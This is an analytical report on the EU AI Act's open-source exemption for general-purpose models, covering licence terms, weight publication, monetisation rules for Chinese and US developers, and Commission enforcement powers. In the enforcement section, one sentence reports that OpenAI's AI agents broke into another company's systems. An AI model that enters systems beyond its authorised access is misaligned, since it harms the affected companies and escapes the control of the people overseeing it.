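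Restrictions also burden people with no harmful plans. They have to work out whether vague terms cover their product, and a company that combines several models may have to follow several different lists. If a developer's list is long, a user may need legal advice for a harmless application. These burdens are a good reason to keep the exception narrow but a weaker reason to abolish it, since a developer would then lose the exemption by adding a single ban on weapons development to an otherwise permissive licence.

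The reasons for the exemption do not clearly settle whether a licence that bans certain uses should qualify. One reason is that outsiders can learn about a model from its published weights. A ban on certain uses does not reduce what they can learn, so it gives the authorities no further reason to require documentation. The other reason is the model's value for research and business, which such a ban can reduce, slightly if it covers only serious dangers and more if it covers a long list of objectionable uses.

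Paragraphs 80 and 84 are easiest to reconcile if paragraph 84 is a narrow exception to a general rule. The Hugging Face guide takes roughly this view, treating acceptable use restrictions as disqualifying in general but accepting that specific, proportionate safety terms may be permissible. The Court of Justice could be stricter, because recital 102 refers to users who can "freely" use a model and mentions no safety exception. It could also be more lenient, because Article 53(2) requires that the licence allow use, and the Article does not include the words "for any purpose".

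The conditions in paragraph 84 give different answers for different bans:

- A ban on developing biological or chemical weapons would almost certainly pass. The danger to public safety is obvious, and the ban affects few legitimate users if the developer words it carefully enough to leave defensive research alone.
- OpenRAIL-M's ban on medical advice is harder to defend. Bad advice can injure people, but the ban also covers carefully tested products that comply with medical device law. A narrower term could address the same risk.
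- Meta's ban on fake reviews and other false online engagement has a reasonable aim, but fake reviews do not normally threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights.
- Google's ban on using Gemma 3 to make pornography covers legal content involving only adults. It probably goes beyond paragraph 84, which does not cover a developer's concern for its reputation.
- A ban on all military use could go either way. Weapons pose a significant risk, but armed forces also use language models for translation and logistics, and the Commission does not allow restrictions that unfairly target particular users.

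A single excessive ban could disqualify the whole licence, so the long policies of Meta and Google are risky even if most of their terms are reasonable. Whether a licence can require later distributors to keep a ban probably depends on the ban itself. If the ban satisfies paragraph 84, the requirement looks like a "comparable" term under paragraph 80, but otherwise it extends an excessive ban to later distributors' licences.

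Paragraph 84 also covers only restrictions on use in particular applications or domains. It does not mention modification, which paragraph 81 protects without exceptions. A developer who forbids people to remove a model's safeguards would therefore probably lose the exemption, even though removing them may be more dangerous than many of the uses the developer could lawfully ban. The developer might instead ban the dangerous uses, but could then object only after someone had used the altered model in one of those ways.

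Developers who want to avoid this uncertainty can use a standard licence and publish their advice on safe use separately. Non-binding advice does not restrict anyone's rights, but it also gives the developer no legal claim against a user who ignores it.

### Copyright in weights

In paragraph 77, the European Commission says that free and open-source licensing "makes use of copyright". This works for software because programmers write code, and copyright gives them the right to control copying. It is doubtful whether copyright protects a model's weights. EU law protects a work only if it is the author's own intellectual creation and reflects free and creative choices. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process calculates the billions of weights.

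If copyright does not protect a model's weights, other rights may not either. The EU's database right covers investment in collecting, checking or presenting existing data, but the Court of Justice has excluded investment in creating the data. Trade secret law protects confidential information, so it is of little use once a developer has published the weights. The code and documentation that accompany a model are easier to protect, but people can often run the weights with other software.

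Developers' licences treat copyright in model weights differently. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires copies to carry a Meta copyright notice and refers to Meta's ownership of the model materials, which include the weights. Moonshot AI kept the MIT licence's copyright notice in its version for Kimi K2. Mistral AI replaced that notice with an "attribution notice", which avoids claiming copyright in the weights.

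If copyright does not protect the weights, a restrictive licence can still work as a contract. Meta's terms, for instance, apply to people who click "I Accept" or use the materials. But a contract generally binds only those who have agreed to it. Someone who gets the weights from another user without accepting the terms might be free to ignore a share-alike term or a ban on certain uses, including bans meant for safety.

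A sensible reading of paragraph 77 starts from its broad definition of a licence, as permissions related to the model "under specified terms and conditions". Under this definition, an Apache 2.0 release qualifies whether or not copyright protects the weights, because the developer has promised everyone the four rights. The paragraph could also be read literally to mean that no licence for weights without copyright protection is free and open-source. That reading is less sensible because it would defeat Article 53(2), which expressly covers models whose weights are public.

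Under the same approach, a provider cannot excuse a restrictive licence on the ground that it is unenforceable. Paragraph 80 says that the licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from attribution and share-alike terms. It also requires a guarantee that the provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use. If Mistral argued that its revenue limit bound no one because nobody owns copyright in the weights, it could claim to satisfy the guarantee automatically, but the licence would still contain the limit. A company that decides not to use the model because of the limit loses the benefit of openness, even if a court would have ruled in its favour.

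A developer who publishes weights with no licence probably does not qualify either. If the weights are unprotected, people may be free to copy and alter them, but Article 53(2) requires a release under a licence. Users would also have to judge whether the developer had any rights to enforce. Adding a short standard licence removes that doubt and takes almost no effort.

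## What must be published with the model

Article 53(2) also requires the developer to make the model's parameters, including the weights, publicly available, along with information on its architecture and usage. Without these, a permissive licence would be of little use, because people could not obtain the model or work out how to run it. The Act does not specify how much information is enough, but paragraphs 90 to 92 of the European Commission's Guidelines set a minimum.

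### The minimum

The architecture is the plan for combining the weights. It includes how many layers the model has, how large they are and how they connect. Nobody can run the model without it.

Under paragraph 91, the developer must publish all this in a format, and with enough clarity and detail, that people can access, use, modify and distribute the model. These are the four rights that the licence has to grant, so the condition ensures that people can exercise them in practice. Paragraph 92 adds that the usage information should cover:

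- the kinds of input the model takes and output it produces, such as text or images;
- its capabilities;
- its limitations;
- the technical means needed to build it into a product, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools, with suitable settings for the intended uses where relevant.

The list does not include training data, training code or test results. A developer must describe the model's limitations but need not explain how it found them. Paragraph 91 omits the freedom to study a model, which Recital 102 mentions. The published information should therefore be enough for people who want to run or adapt a model, but it may not be enough to work out why the model behaves as it does.

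*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found that 66.4% of about three million model repositories on Hugging Face had a model card. The study checked only that the file existed. A developer can publish usage information outside the model card, for example in a technical report, but a general-purpose model with no published usage information does not qualify for the exemptions, whatever its licence.

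### Four doubtful cases

The Commission gives no examples for this condition, so developers have to apply the general test themselves.

Weights offered through a sign-up form are probably still publicly available if everyone who completes the form receives them, but not if the developer chooses whom to admit, for instance only academics. The developer must also use the personal data it collects only for security. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a form that records users' agreement to an acceptable use policy and lets the developers send updates to those who deploy the model. Under the security requirement, the developers could use this data to send a warning about a security flaw, but not a newsletter about new features.

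A developer can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. Storing the larger Apertus 1.5 model's weights in a quarter of the space, for example, would reduce it from about 132 gigabytes to about 33. If a developer publishes only the compressed version and sells access to the original, the compressed version probably qualifies for the open-source exemption, because people can run it, train it further and pass it on. The original does not qualify, because its weights are not public, so the developer still has to document it. If the developer never offers the original to anyone, only the compressed version is on the market, and the original does not need to be documented. A file that only the developer's own program can open would not qualify in either case, because it prevents modification.

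A release fails the publication requirement if its description of the architecture is too vague for anyone to run the weights. An example is a new design described only as "a transformer with 20 billion parameters". Publishing readable code that runs the model would probably solve the problem, because such code specifies the architecture exactly. A compiled program that hides the design would not, because people could use the model but could hardly modify it.

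**An open base model with a closed chat version.** Developers usually train a base model to continue text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database hosted at Radboud University, scores the availability of the two sets of weights separately. If the two versions count as separate models, the base model can qualify for the exemption but the chat version cannot. If they count as one model, even the base model's exemption is doubtful, because the developer has published only part of the model. Either way, the developer must document the chat version in full. The Apertus developers avoided this problem by publishing the base models and the results of each later training stage.

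### Stricter definitions

The Open Source Initiative requires much more in its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024. A developer must provide the model in the form that people would prefer for modifying it, which has three parts:

- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete source code for training and running the model, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- information about the training data that is detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

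The data information must cover all the training data, including data the developer cannot share. It must explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that others can get, free or for a fee, and say where.

The Commission and the Initiative both want people to be able to modify models, but have different kinds of modification in mind. With the weights alone, a hospital can train a model further on its own records. To retrain the model without a source that the developer used, such as a collection of pirated books, it would also need the code and the data information.

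The definition does not require developers to share all their training data. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, they must share data that anyone may copy and pass on, but the law may let them train on other data, such as medical records, without letting them share it. In the Initiative's view, requiring developers to publish everything would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. According to *MusGO* (2025), a framework for rating the openness of music generators, some critics find the definition too strict, while advocates of open data consider it a form of "open-washing", or claiming openness while withholding what matters.

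In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, approved four labels for different degrees of openness. They are not binding. From most to least open, they are:

- "Open Source AI with Open Data", which requires the weights, all the code and the full training data;
- "Open Source AI", which lets developers replace data with a detailed description where sharing is legally or technically impossible;
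- "Open Weights AI", which requires the weights and the code for running the model, under an open-source licence;
- "Weights Available AI", for models whose licence restricts their use.

The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the labels, acknowledges that the second allows fewer exceptions for data than the Initiative's own definition. The EU exemption is closest to "Open Weights AI", but the two treat safety restrictions differently. A licence that bans weapons development could satisfy the Commission but would put the model in the G7's lowest category.

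Publishing all the code and data does not let outsiders confirm that this code and data produced the published weights. Training is not fully deterministic, so repeating it can give slightly different results. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a small language model trained in a reproducible way, so that many outsiders can each check part of the training run.

### Apertus 1.5 and gpt-oss

Apertus 1.5 is one of the best-documented open models. Its developers published the weights, the training code and a list of every dataset with its version and licence. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took roughly 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the 10^25 threshold, so the exemption is available in principle.

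OpenAI's gpt-oss models are an example of the opposite approach. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, described them as having open weights and an Apache 2.0 licence but "minimal disclosure otherwise".

The table compares what the two developers published with what each standard requires, leaving licence terms aside.

| Standard | What the developer must publish | Apertus 1.5 | gpt-oss |
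|---|---|---|---|
| EU exemption | Weights, and information on architecture and usage | Meets it | Probably meets it |
| Open Source AI Definition | Weights, training code and detailed data information | Meets it | Fails |
| G7's "Open Source AI with Open Data" | The same, plus all the training data | Largely meets it | Fails |
| *OPEN-1B*'s auditable training | A training run that outsiders can verify | Does not claim to | Fails |

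Apertus only "largely" meets the G7's highest standard because people must get some of the data from its original providers. Many image datasets consist of web addresses, and some of the images they link to may disappear. If Apertus's use policy binds users, it could also conflict with the Open Source AI Definition, which requires freedom to use a model for any purpose.

The two developers would get the same relief under the EU exemption despite this difference. The AI Accountability Lab could not find a training summary for gpt-oss, but its absence would not affect the exemption, because publishing a summary is a separate duty. A provider that neglects this duty can be fined but keeps its relief from the other paperwork.

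### How much developers disclose

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) measures what developers disclose about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from most of its data. Islam and Zaman assessed 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 yes-or-no indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an existing scorecard. A release got a point only if official documents fully met an indicator's requirements. They used GPT-5.6 to find evidence and propose scores, then both checked all of them.

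The 27 open-weight releases scored 5.19 out of 24 on average, and none scored more than 10. The developers of the other 14 releases also gave substantial access to training code and to data or information for reproducing the model. Those releases averaged 16.07, and none scored less than 14. OLMo 3 scored 17, the first version of Apertus scored 15, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 3. The researchers point out that the gap results partly from their method, because access to code and data both defines the groups and earns points.

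The scores on individual indicators avoid some of this problem. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 came with adequate information on the amount of data, but only five on how the developer acquired it. None met the indicator for the mix of subject areas. Only two of all 41 releases met the indicator for training compute, although some developers gave partial figures, such as chip hours. Nearly all the models in the study have a technical report, so the average for all open-weight models is probably lower.

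Transparency scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in six. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. The decline began with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, before the exemption applied, so the exemption cannot have started it. But a developer in this position can disclose less about its data without losing the exemption.

### The open-washing argument

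Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, regard the exemption as an implicit exchange in which developers get relief from some duties and should in return contribute something valuable to Europe's economy and AI community. A company can satisfy the wording while contributing little, for example by withholding parts of the technology or its documentation, restricting access, or publishing a model that few others can afford to run. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who created the European Open Source AI Index, similarly argue that Meta markets Llama as open source but has opened little except the weights, "the most inscrutable component".

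The Guidelines, which the Commission published after *Red Teaming AI Policy* appeared, rule out some of these tactics. A developer now risks losing the exemption if its licence is restrictive or if it fails to describe the model's limitations. The developer may still keep its data and training code secret, and the Guidelines don't limit how expensive a model may be to run.

The criticism is convincing on transparency. Recital 102 assumes that open releases are transparent, yet Islam and Zaman found that open-weight developers disclosed little about how they had trained their models. The criticism is less convincing on economic grounds, because a company can build a useful product on gpt-oss without seeing the training data or paying OpenAI.

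Defenders of the EU standard can reply that almost no model would qualify if the training data had to be published. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) reports that only two of the 50 best models on EvalPlus, a coding test, had open training data, and both were versions of StarCoder2. Requiring only information about the data would help less than one might expect. When volunteers tested the Open Source Initiative's definition, OLMo and Pythia passed, but Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) warns that a strict reading could discourage developers from releasing such models.

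That warning seems exaggerated for models without systemic risk. A developer that failed a stricter test could still publish its weights. It would lose only the open-source exemptions, which matter far less to OpenAI or Meta than to a small team.

A better objection to a stricter test is that it might reveal little to the public. Developers that failed it would owe documentation to the authorities and to companies that build on their models, not to the public. The public would learn more only if developers published their data or code to keep the exemption. Large companies would have little reason to do so, since publishing would save them some paperwork but might expose them to copyright claims. Copyright also hinders developers who want to be open. According to Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026), restrictions and legal uncertainty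 hamper even publicly funded European projects.

The Open Source AI Definition requires enough information for a skilled person to build an equivalent model. The training summary that all providers must publish gives some of this information, but it is too general to meet that requirement.

The EU could also reward openness with money. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) proposes that the EU fund only projects that meet the Initiative's definition, with further rewards for those that go beyond it. Unlike the exemption, a grant could cover the cost of preparing data for publication.

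## When a free model counts as monetised

According to the European Commission, a developer can lose the exemption by monetising its model, even if it chooses a suitable licence and publishes everything the Act requires. This condition comes from recital 103, which covers open-source AI components in general. Under that recital, components "provided against a price or otherwise monetised" should not benefit from the Act's open-source exceptions. Articles 53(2) and 54(6), which create the exemption, do not mention money, and neither does recital 104, which explains it.

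The Commission can argue that it is only interpreting the words "free and open-source", which the articles leave undefined. Courts read articles in the light of the recitals, and recital 103 expressly includes general-purpose AI models among the components it covers. In its FAQ, the Commission makes the no-monetisation condition part of the licence test: a qualifying licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution "without monetisation". The condition also makes sense as policy, because a company that charges for its model can spend some of the income on documentation.

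A provider could reply that the legislators listed the conditions in the articles and left this one out. The Court of Justice has held that a recital cannot justify departing from an article or reading it in a way that clearly contradicts its wording. In software licensing, "free" traditionally means freedom rather than price, and the French version of the Act uses the word *libre*. An MIT licence gives users the same rights however the developer earns money.

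The strength of the provider's case depends on its business model. A provider that charges for commercial use withholds a right that Article 53(2) requires the licence to grant, and one that offers the model only through its own paid website has not made the weights public. Both fail the conditions in the articles, so it hardly matters whether a recital can add another. The provider has a much better case if anyone can download the weights under a permissive licence and it profits in some other way, such as from personal data.

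### What counts and what does not

The Commission added detail on monetisation after consulting on a draft, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out. Paragraphs 86 and 87 of the final Guidelines treat the following as monetisation:

- allowing free academic use but charging for commercial use or for use above a certain scale;
- charging for support or other services without which the model would not work or be accessible;
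- making users buy support, training or maintenance to get access;
- hosting the model only on the provider's own platform, if users have to pay or see paid advertisements;
- requiring personal data for access, use, modification or redistribution, unless the provider processes the data only for the model's security and without commercial gain.

The following do not count as monetisation under paragraphs 88 and 89 and recital 103:

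- optional paid services that leave the free model fully usable;
- premium versions, extra tools, update systems and plug-ins that nobody has to buy;
- publication on an open repository;
- transactions between microenterprises.

Under EU law, a microenterprise normally has fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. Such a firm could afford to train a small general-purpose model. Training one with 10^23 operations would take about 56,000 chip hours at half the peak speed of an H100, or $112,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It is less clear how the firm could sell the model and remain exempt. The Commission defines access as the right to obtain a model without payment, but does not explain how a sale between two microenterprises could meet that definition. A sale to a larger customer falls outside the exception.

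The Guidelines are more lenient than recital 103 on services and stricter on data. The recital lists "technical support or other services" as forms of monetisation without specifying whether users must have to buy them. On data, it allows uses that improve security, compatibility or interoperability, whereas the Commission allows only those that improve security. A provider that follows the Guidelines should face little risk of enforcement by the Commission, but the Court of Justice could read the recital differently on either point.

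### Commercial but free of charge

Commercial activity helps determine whether the Act applies to a model, and a release can be commercial even if it is free. Monetisation matters only afterwards, when a provider with duties under the Act wants to claim the exemption.

A cloud company might publish a model under Apache 2.0 to attract customers to its data centres. The Act applies because the company is acting commercially, but the company can still be exempt because people pay nothing to download the model. A hobbyist who publishes a model once, with no commercial purpose, probably has no duties under Chapter V and so needs no exemption.

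The exemption is useful only if a model can be commercial without being monetised. If only monetised models were commercial, every model covered by Chapter V would be monetised, and hardly any provider could qualify. Providers therefore cannot simply apply the rule in the Cyber Resilience Act's recital that open-source software is not commercial unless its maker monetises it. That rule would take nearly all eligible models out of Chapter V, leaving Article 53(2) with almost no effect.

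Companies therefore cannot avoid the Act simply by charging nothing, nor by keeping a model private. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models that a company never releases. The Commission considers a model used internally to be placed on the market at least if it is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or if its use affects people's rights there. A private model cannot qualify for the exemption, because its weights are not public.

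### Paid APIs and premium models

Many developers publish a model's weights and also sell access to the model through their own API. On 13 August 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released new weights for V4-Pro under the MIT licence and announced higher API prices. The price of a million output tokens at peak times rose from 6 to 27 yuan, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese article on how open-model companies make money.

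This business model passes the Commission's test, whatever the API costs, because anyone may run V4-Pro on their own hardware or buy access from another host. The Commission's reading fits recital 102, which presents open models as a source of economic growth, better than a literal reading of recital 103 does. A paid API is a service related to the model, so the literal reading could deny the exemption here. It would also exclude most companies that publish open models, because they have to earn money somehow. The largest models discussed here may still be ineligible if they carry systemic risk.

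Optional paid hosting can become hard to avoid when a model is very large. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so most companies that want to use it will have to pay someone to run it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that other hosts could not match his company's costs. But high hardware costs should not count as monetisation by the developer if customers can choose another host. When Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. A model would count as monetised if it ran only with software its developer sold.

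A developer may also give one model away and sell a better one. OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 and charges for access to stronger models whose weights it keeps private. Paragraph 88 allows this as long as the free model remains fully usable.

The free version's exemption is less certain if the free and paid versions come from the same large training run, because the European Commission treats all versions a provider develops from one such run as a single model. The same problem arises with an open base model and a closed chat version. Paragraph 88 supports letting the free version keep its exemption, since it expressly mentions "premium versions of the model".

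### Revenue limits and revenue shares

Several Chinese developers now let most people use their best models for free but require large companies, or companies in certain businesses, to negotiate. The table shows the terms that Huxiu compared in August 2026. "Model hosts" are companies that sell others access to a model.

| Developer and model | Who needs a separate agreement for commercial use |
|---|---|
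| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Nobody (MIT licence) |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3-Flash | Nobody (MIT licence) |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody (Apache 2.0) |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | Model hosts and makers of coding or office assistants, if their group earns over $50 million a year |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | The same kinds of business, whatever they earn |
| MiniMax M3 | Companies whose product using the model earns over $20 million a year |
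| MiniMax M2.7 | All commercial users |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | Model hosts whose group earns over $20 million in any 12 months |

The last five models probably count as monetised, because their terms resemble the Commission's example of free academic use with paid commercial or large-scale use. The defence that a licence requires an agreement and not a payment would be weak, even if the developer never charged anyone, because the Commission also rejects licences that require separate commercial permission for specific uses.

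Except in MiniMax M3's case, these limits do not depend on how much a company earns from the model. A start-up that earned $19 million a year entirely from selling access to K3 would owe Moonshot nothing, while a cloud company with billions in revenue would need an agreement before selling any K3 tokens. This difference does not matter for the exemption, because a developer that charges only the largest companies is still charging for use.

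Moonshot has begun to use its licence to ask for a share of hosts' revenue. *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (Global Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August 2026 about hosting K3. A deal would be the first big one of its kind between a Chinese AI company and a major US cloud provider, according to Reuters. Moonshot reportedly wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services, but the talks were at an early stage.

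Such a deal monetises the model if the host is paying for permission to sell access to it, but not if the host is paying for an optional service. Suppose a cloud company agrees to give DeepSeek 30% of its V4-Pro revenue in return for engineering help and early access to the next model. This does not monetise V4-Pro, because the MIT licence already allows the company to host it for free. An identical contract for K3 would count as monetisation, because a large host needs an agreement to sell access to K3.

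The US cloud company DigitalOcean already has a commercial agreement with Moonshot. Its chief executive told Reuters that the paid partnership includes help with deployment and early access to future models. These services would normally be optional, but DigitalOcean needs Moonshot's agreement with or without them because it earns far more than $20 million a year.

Moonshot AI also waives the requirement for companies that use K3 through its "certified inference partners". Many customers therefore don't have to negotiate, but the waiver does not make K3 free in the sense of recital 103. Moonshot decides which partners to certify, and large hosts without an agreement are still not allowed to sell access.

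### How far Chinese developers have moved towards charging

In a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that "the monetization phase has begun". The committees regard free distribution as a state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and think the terms are beginning to change with the new licences.

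The licences show a less uniform trend. Moonshot moved from an attribution clause for Kimi K2 to compulsory agreements for K3, but MiniMax relaxed its terms between M2.7 and M3. Zhipu first limited ChatGLM-6B to non-commercial research, later allowed commercial use after registration, and now uses the MIT licence for its main open models. Alibaba required very large companies to apply for permission in 2023, then released many models under Apache 2.0, and now restricts its flagship again while keeping a smaller model open.

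There is stronger evidence that these companies are earning more from paid services. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was 724 million yuan, of which 534 million came from installing models on customers' own systems and 190 million from its cloud API. API income had almost tripled in a year. In the first quarter of 2026, Zhipu raised API prices by 83%, yet use grew by 400%. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a projection from current sales, passed $100 million in early March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Moonshot introduced the K3 licence months later.

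Income from the licences themselves is still unproven. Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, well below the revenue limits in the K3 and Qwen3.8-Max licences. In China, the limits mainly affect the big cloud companies. A developer that wants both income and the EU exemption can do as Zhipu does, making money from services while keeping the licence permissive.

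### Apps and sign-up pages that collect data

Some developers offer a free chatbot and use what people type into it to improve their products. Whether this monetises the underlying model depends on whether people can also get the model without the chatbot. In paragraph 87, the Commission addresses access or use "requiring" personal data. If anyone can download the weights without giving any data, the chatbot is an optional extra, much like a paid API. If the chatbot is the only way to use the model, the weights are not public, so the exemption does not apply anyway.

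Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) cover its Kimi apps and websites and refer users to a separate privacy policy and an agreement for paid services. People who run downloaded Kimi weights on their own computers do not have to use any of these services, so under the Guidelines, data collection in the Kimi app would not by itself make a downloadable model monetised. Recital 103 is less clear, because it refers to "the use of personal data" without limiting this to data that users had to provide.

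The data rule causes more trouble for sign-up pages. Many developers ask for a name and an email address before a download. A university might use the addresses to announce new versions, invite people to a workshop or show a funder how many countries its users come from. None of these uses is for security, so on a literal reading the university has monetised the model, even if it earns nothing from it. Even a download counter that stores visitors' IP addresses could break the rule.

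The Commission's allowance for user verification does not cover such uses. Under recital 103, however, using an open repository is not in itself monetisation, which helps developers who publish on a site that requires an account. A developer that adds its own form to the repository's page has less protection, because it decides what data to collect and why.

A developer could also require an email address only for security warnings and offer the newsletter through an optional box, so that nobody has to accept marketing to get the model. This should satisfy paragraph 87, although the Commission's words "exclusively and strictly limited" leave some doubt about using the same address for both purposes. The developer can rely on recital 103 for notices about compatibility, such as a change in file format, since the recital expressly allows that purpose.

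A rule on data is reasonable because without one, a company could give away a model in exchange for detailed profiles of its users, sell the profiles and still call the model free. But paragraph 87 has no exception for small amounts of data or for uses without commercial value. The Commission could fix this by treating data as payment only when the provider gains commercially from it. Until then, it is safest for a developer to offer the download without a form and put the newsletter on a separate page.

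## How the exemption is claimed, checked and passed on

A developer that meets the conditions on licence, publication and payment doesn't have to apply for the exemption, and the Act provides no application form, certificate or register. The European Commission wrote the Guidelines partly to help developers work out for themselves whether they are exempt, and it stresses that each case needs its own assessment. By contrast, providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission within two weeks, and Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of these models.

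Because developers assess for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, a small laboratory does not have to wait for approval before it releases a model. But a company that wants to build on the model has no official list to consult. It has to read the licence and the repository page and decide whether the exemption applies, and it may disagree with the developer.

### When a provider is wrong or changes the licence

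Suppose a company outside the EU publishes a model under a licence that requires large firms to buy a separate commercial licence. The company calls the model open source, assumes that it is exempt and prepares no documentation. The licence never qualified for the exemption, so the company has been in breach since the release, even though the AI Office noticed only later. It should have had a technical file, an information pack for companies building on the model, and a representative in the EU.

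The Commission can fine the company only if it acted intentionally or negligently, according to the current text of *Article 101* on the Commission's website. Since the Guidelines expressly reject such licences, the company would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. A university that lost the exemption over a newsletter sign-up form would have a better defence. The Commission must in any case consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

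Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office if they believe its licence disqualifies the developer from the exemption. The developer's own staff can use a separate whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

A mistake about training compute can be more serious. If a provider overlooks that its model has passed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and does not notify the Commission, the systemic-risk duties still apply from the moment the model passed it. The Commission can then designate the model and fine the provider for failing to notify. If the Commission instead designates a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider.

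Neither the Act nor the Guidelines explains what happens when a provider changes its licence. The most natural reading is that the exemption lasts only as long as its conditions are met. On that reading, a provider that moves from Apache 2.0 to a non-commercial licence would have to meet the documentation requirements from the date of the change. People who already have the model could keep using it under Apache 2.0, which is irrevocable, but this would not help new users who are offered only the new licence.

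A developer based outside the EU should appoint a representative before switching from an open licence to a restrictive one, because Article 54 requires a representative before a non-exempt model goes on the market. Switching from a restrictive licence to an open one should end the duty to keep documentation but would not excuse earlier breaches. In both cases, a dated copy of the licence and the repository page would help the developer prove which terms applied when.

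### Models released before August 2025

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the release date can matter as much as the licence. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and therefore has until the 2027 deadline. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, three days after the cutoff, so it has had to provide a copyright policy and a training summary from the start.

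The later deadline covers an older model throughout its lifecycle, so it should also cover updates that the same provider develops from the original training run. It does not cover a new model trained from scratch. The deadline also applies to developers who are not exempt. Meta's licence for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fails the Commission's test, so Meta must document the model, but it has until August 2027 to do so.

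A company that modifies someone else's older model heavily enough to become a provider probably gets no extra time, because it places a new model on the market under its own name and that release date should count.

### The Commission's powers

The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical compliance dialogues, which it calls its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's Q&A page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If these are not enough, the Commission can use four formal powers, which it has had since 2 August 2026.

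- **Requests for information (Article 91).** The Commission can ask for existing documents and for anything else it needs to assess compliance.
- **Evaluations (Article 92).** It can test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has received is insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks.
- **Measures (Article 93).** It can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, although nobody can call back copies that people have already downloaded.
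- **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot observe the tests.

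Much of this is unnecessary for an open model. The AI Office can download the weights and test them on its own computers without asking the developer or leaving a trace in the developer's logs. It would still need the developer's help to see any private training code or to examine a hosted version with extra safeguards.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply must be in an official EU language, and the provider must translate any evidence that is not in one, so a Chinese developer would have to translate any internal Chinese-language records it submits. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

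In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can temporarily stop a provider from offering a model without first opening proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could use its strongest powers "in extreme cases", restricting, withdrawing or even recalling models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering questions about OpenAI's AI agents, which had broken into another company's systems that summer.

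### The first requests

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, described them two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Her account suggests that there were two groups of requests.

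Some developers of the "most advanced" models had to explain how they manage risks. The Commission asked how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

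The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The exemption does not protect open-source developers here, because they must still publish the summary and comply with copyright rules. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request and then fine it, according to Euractiv.

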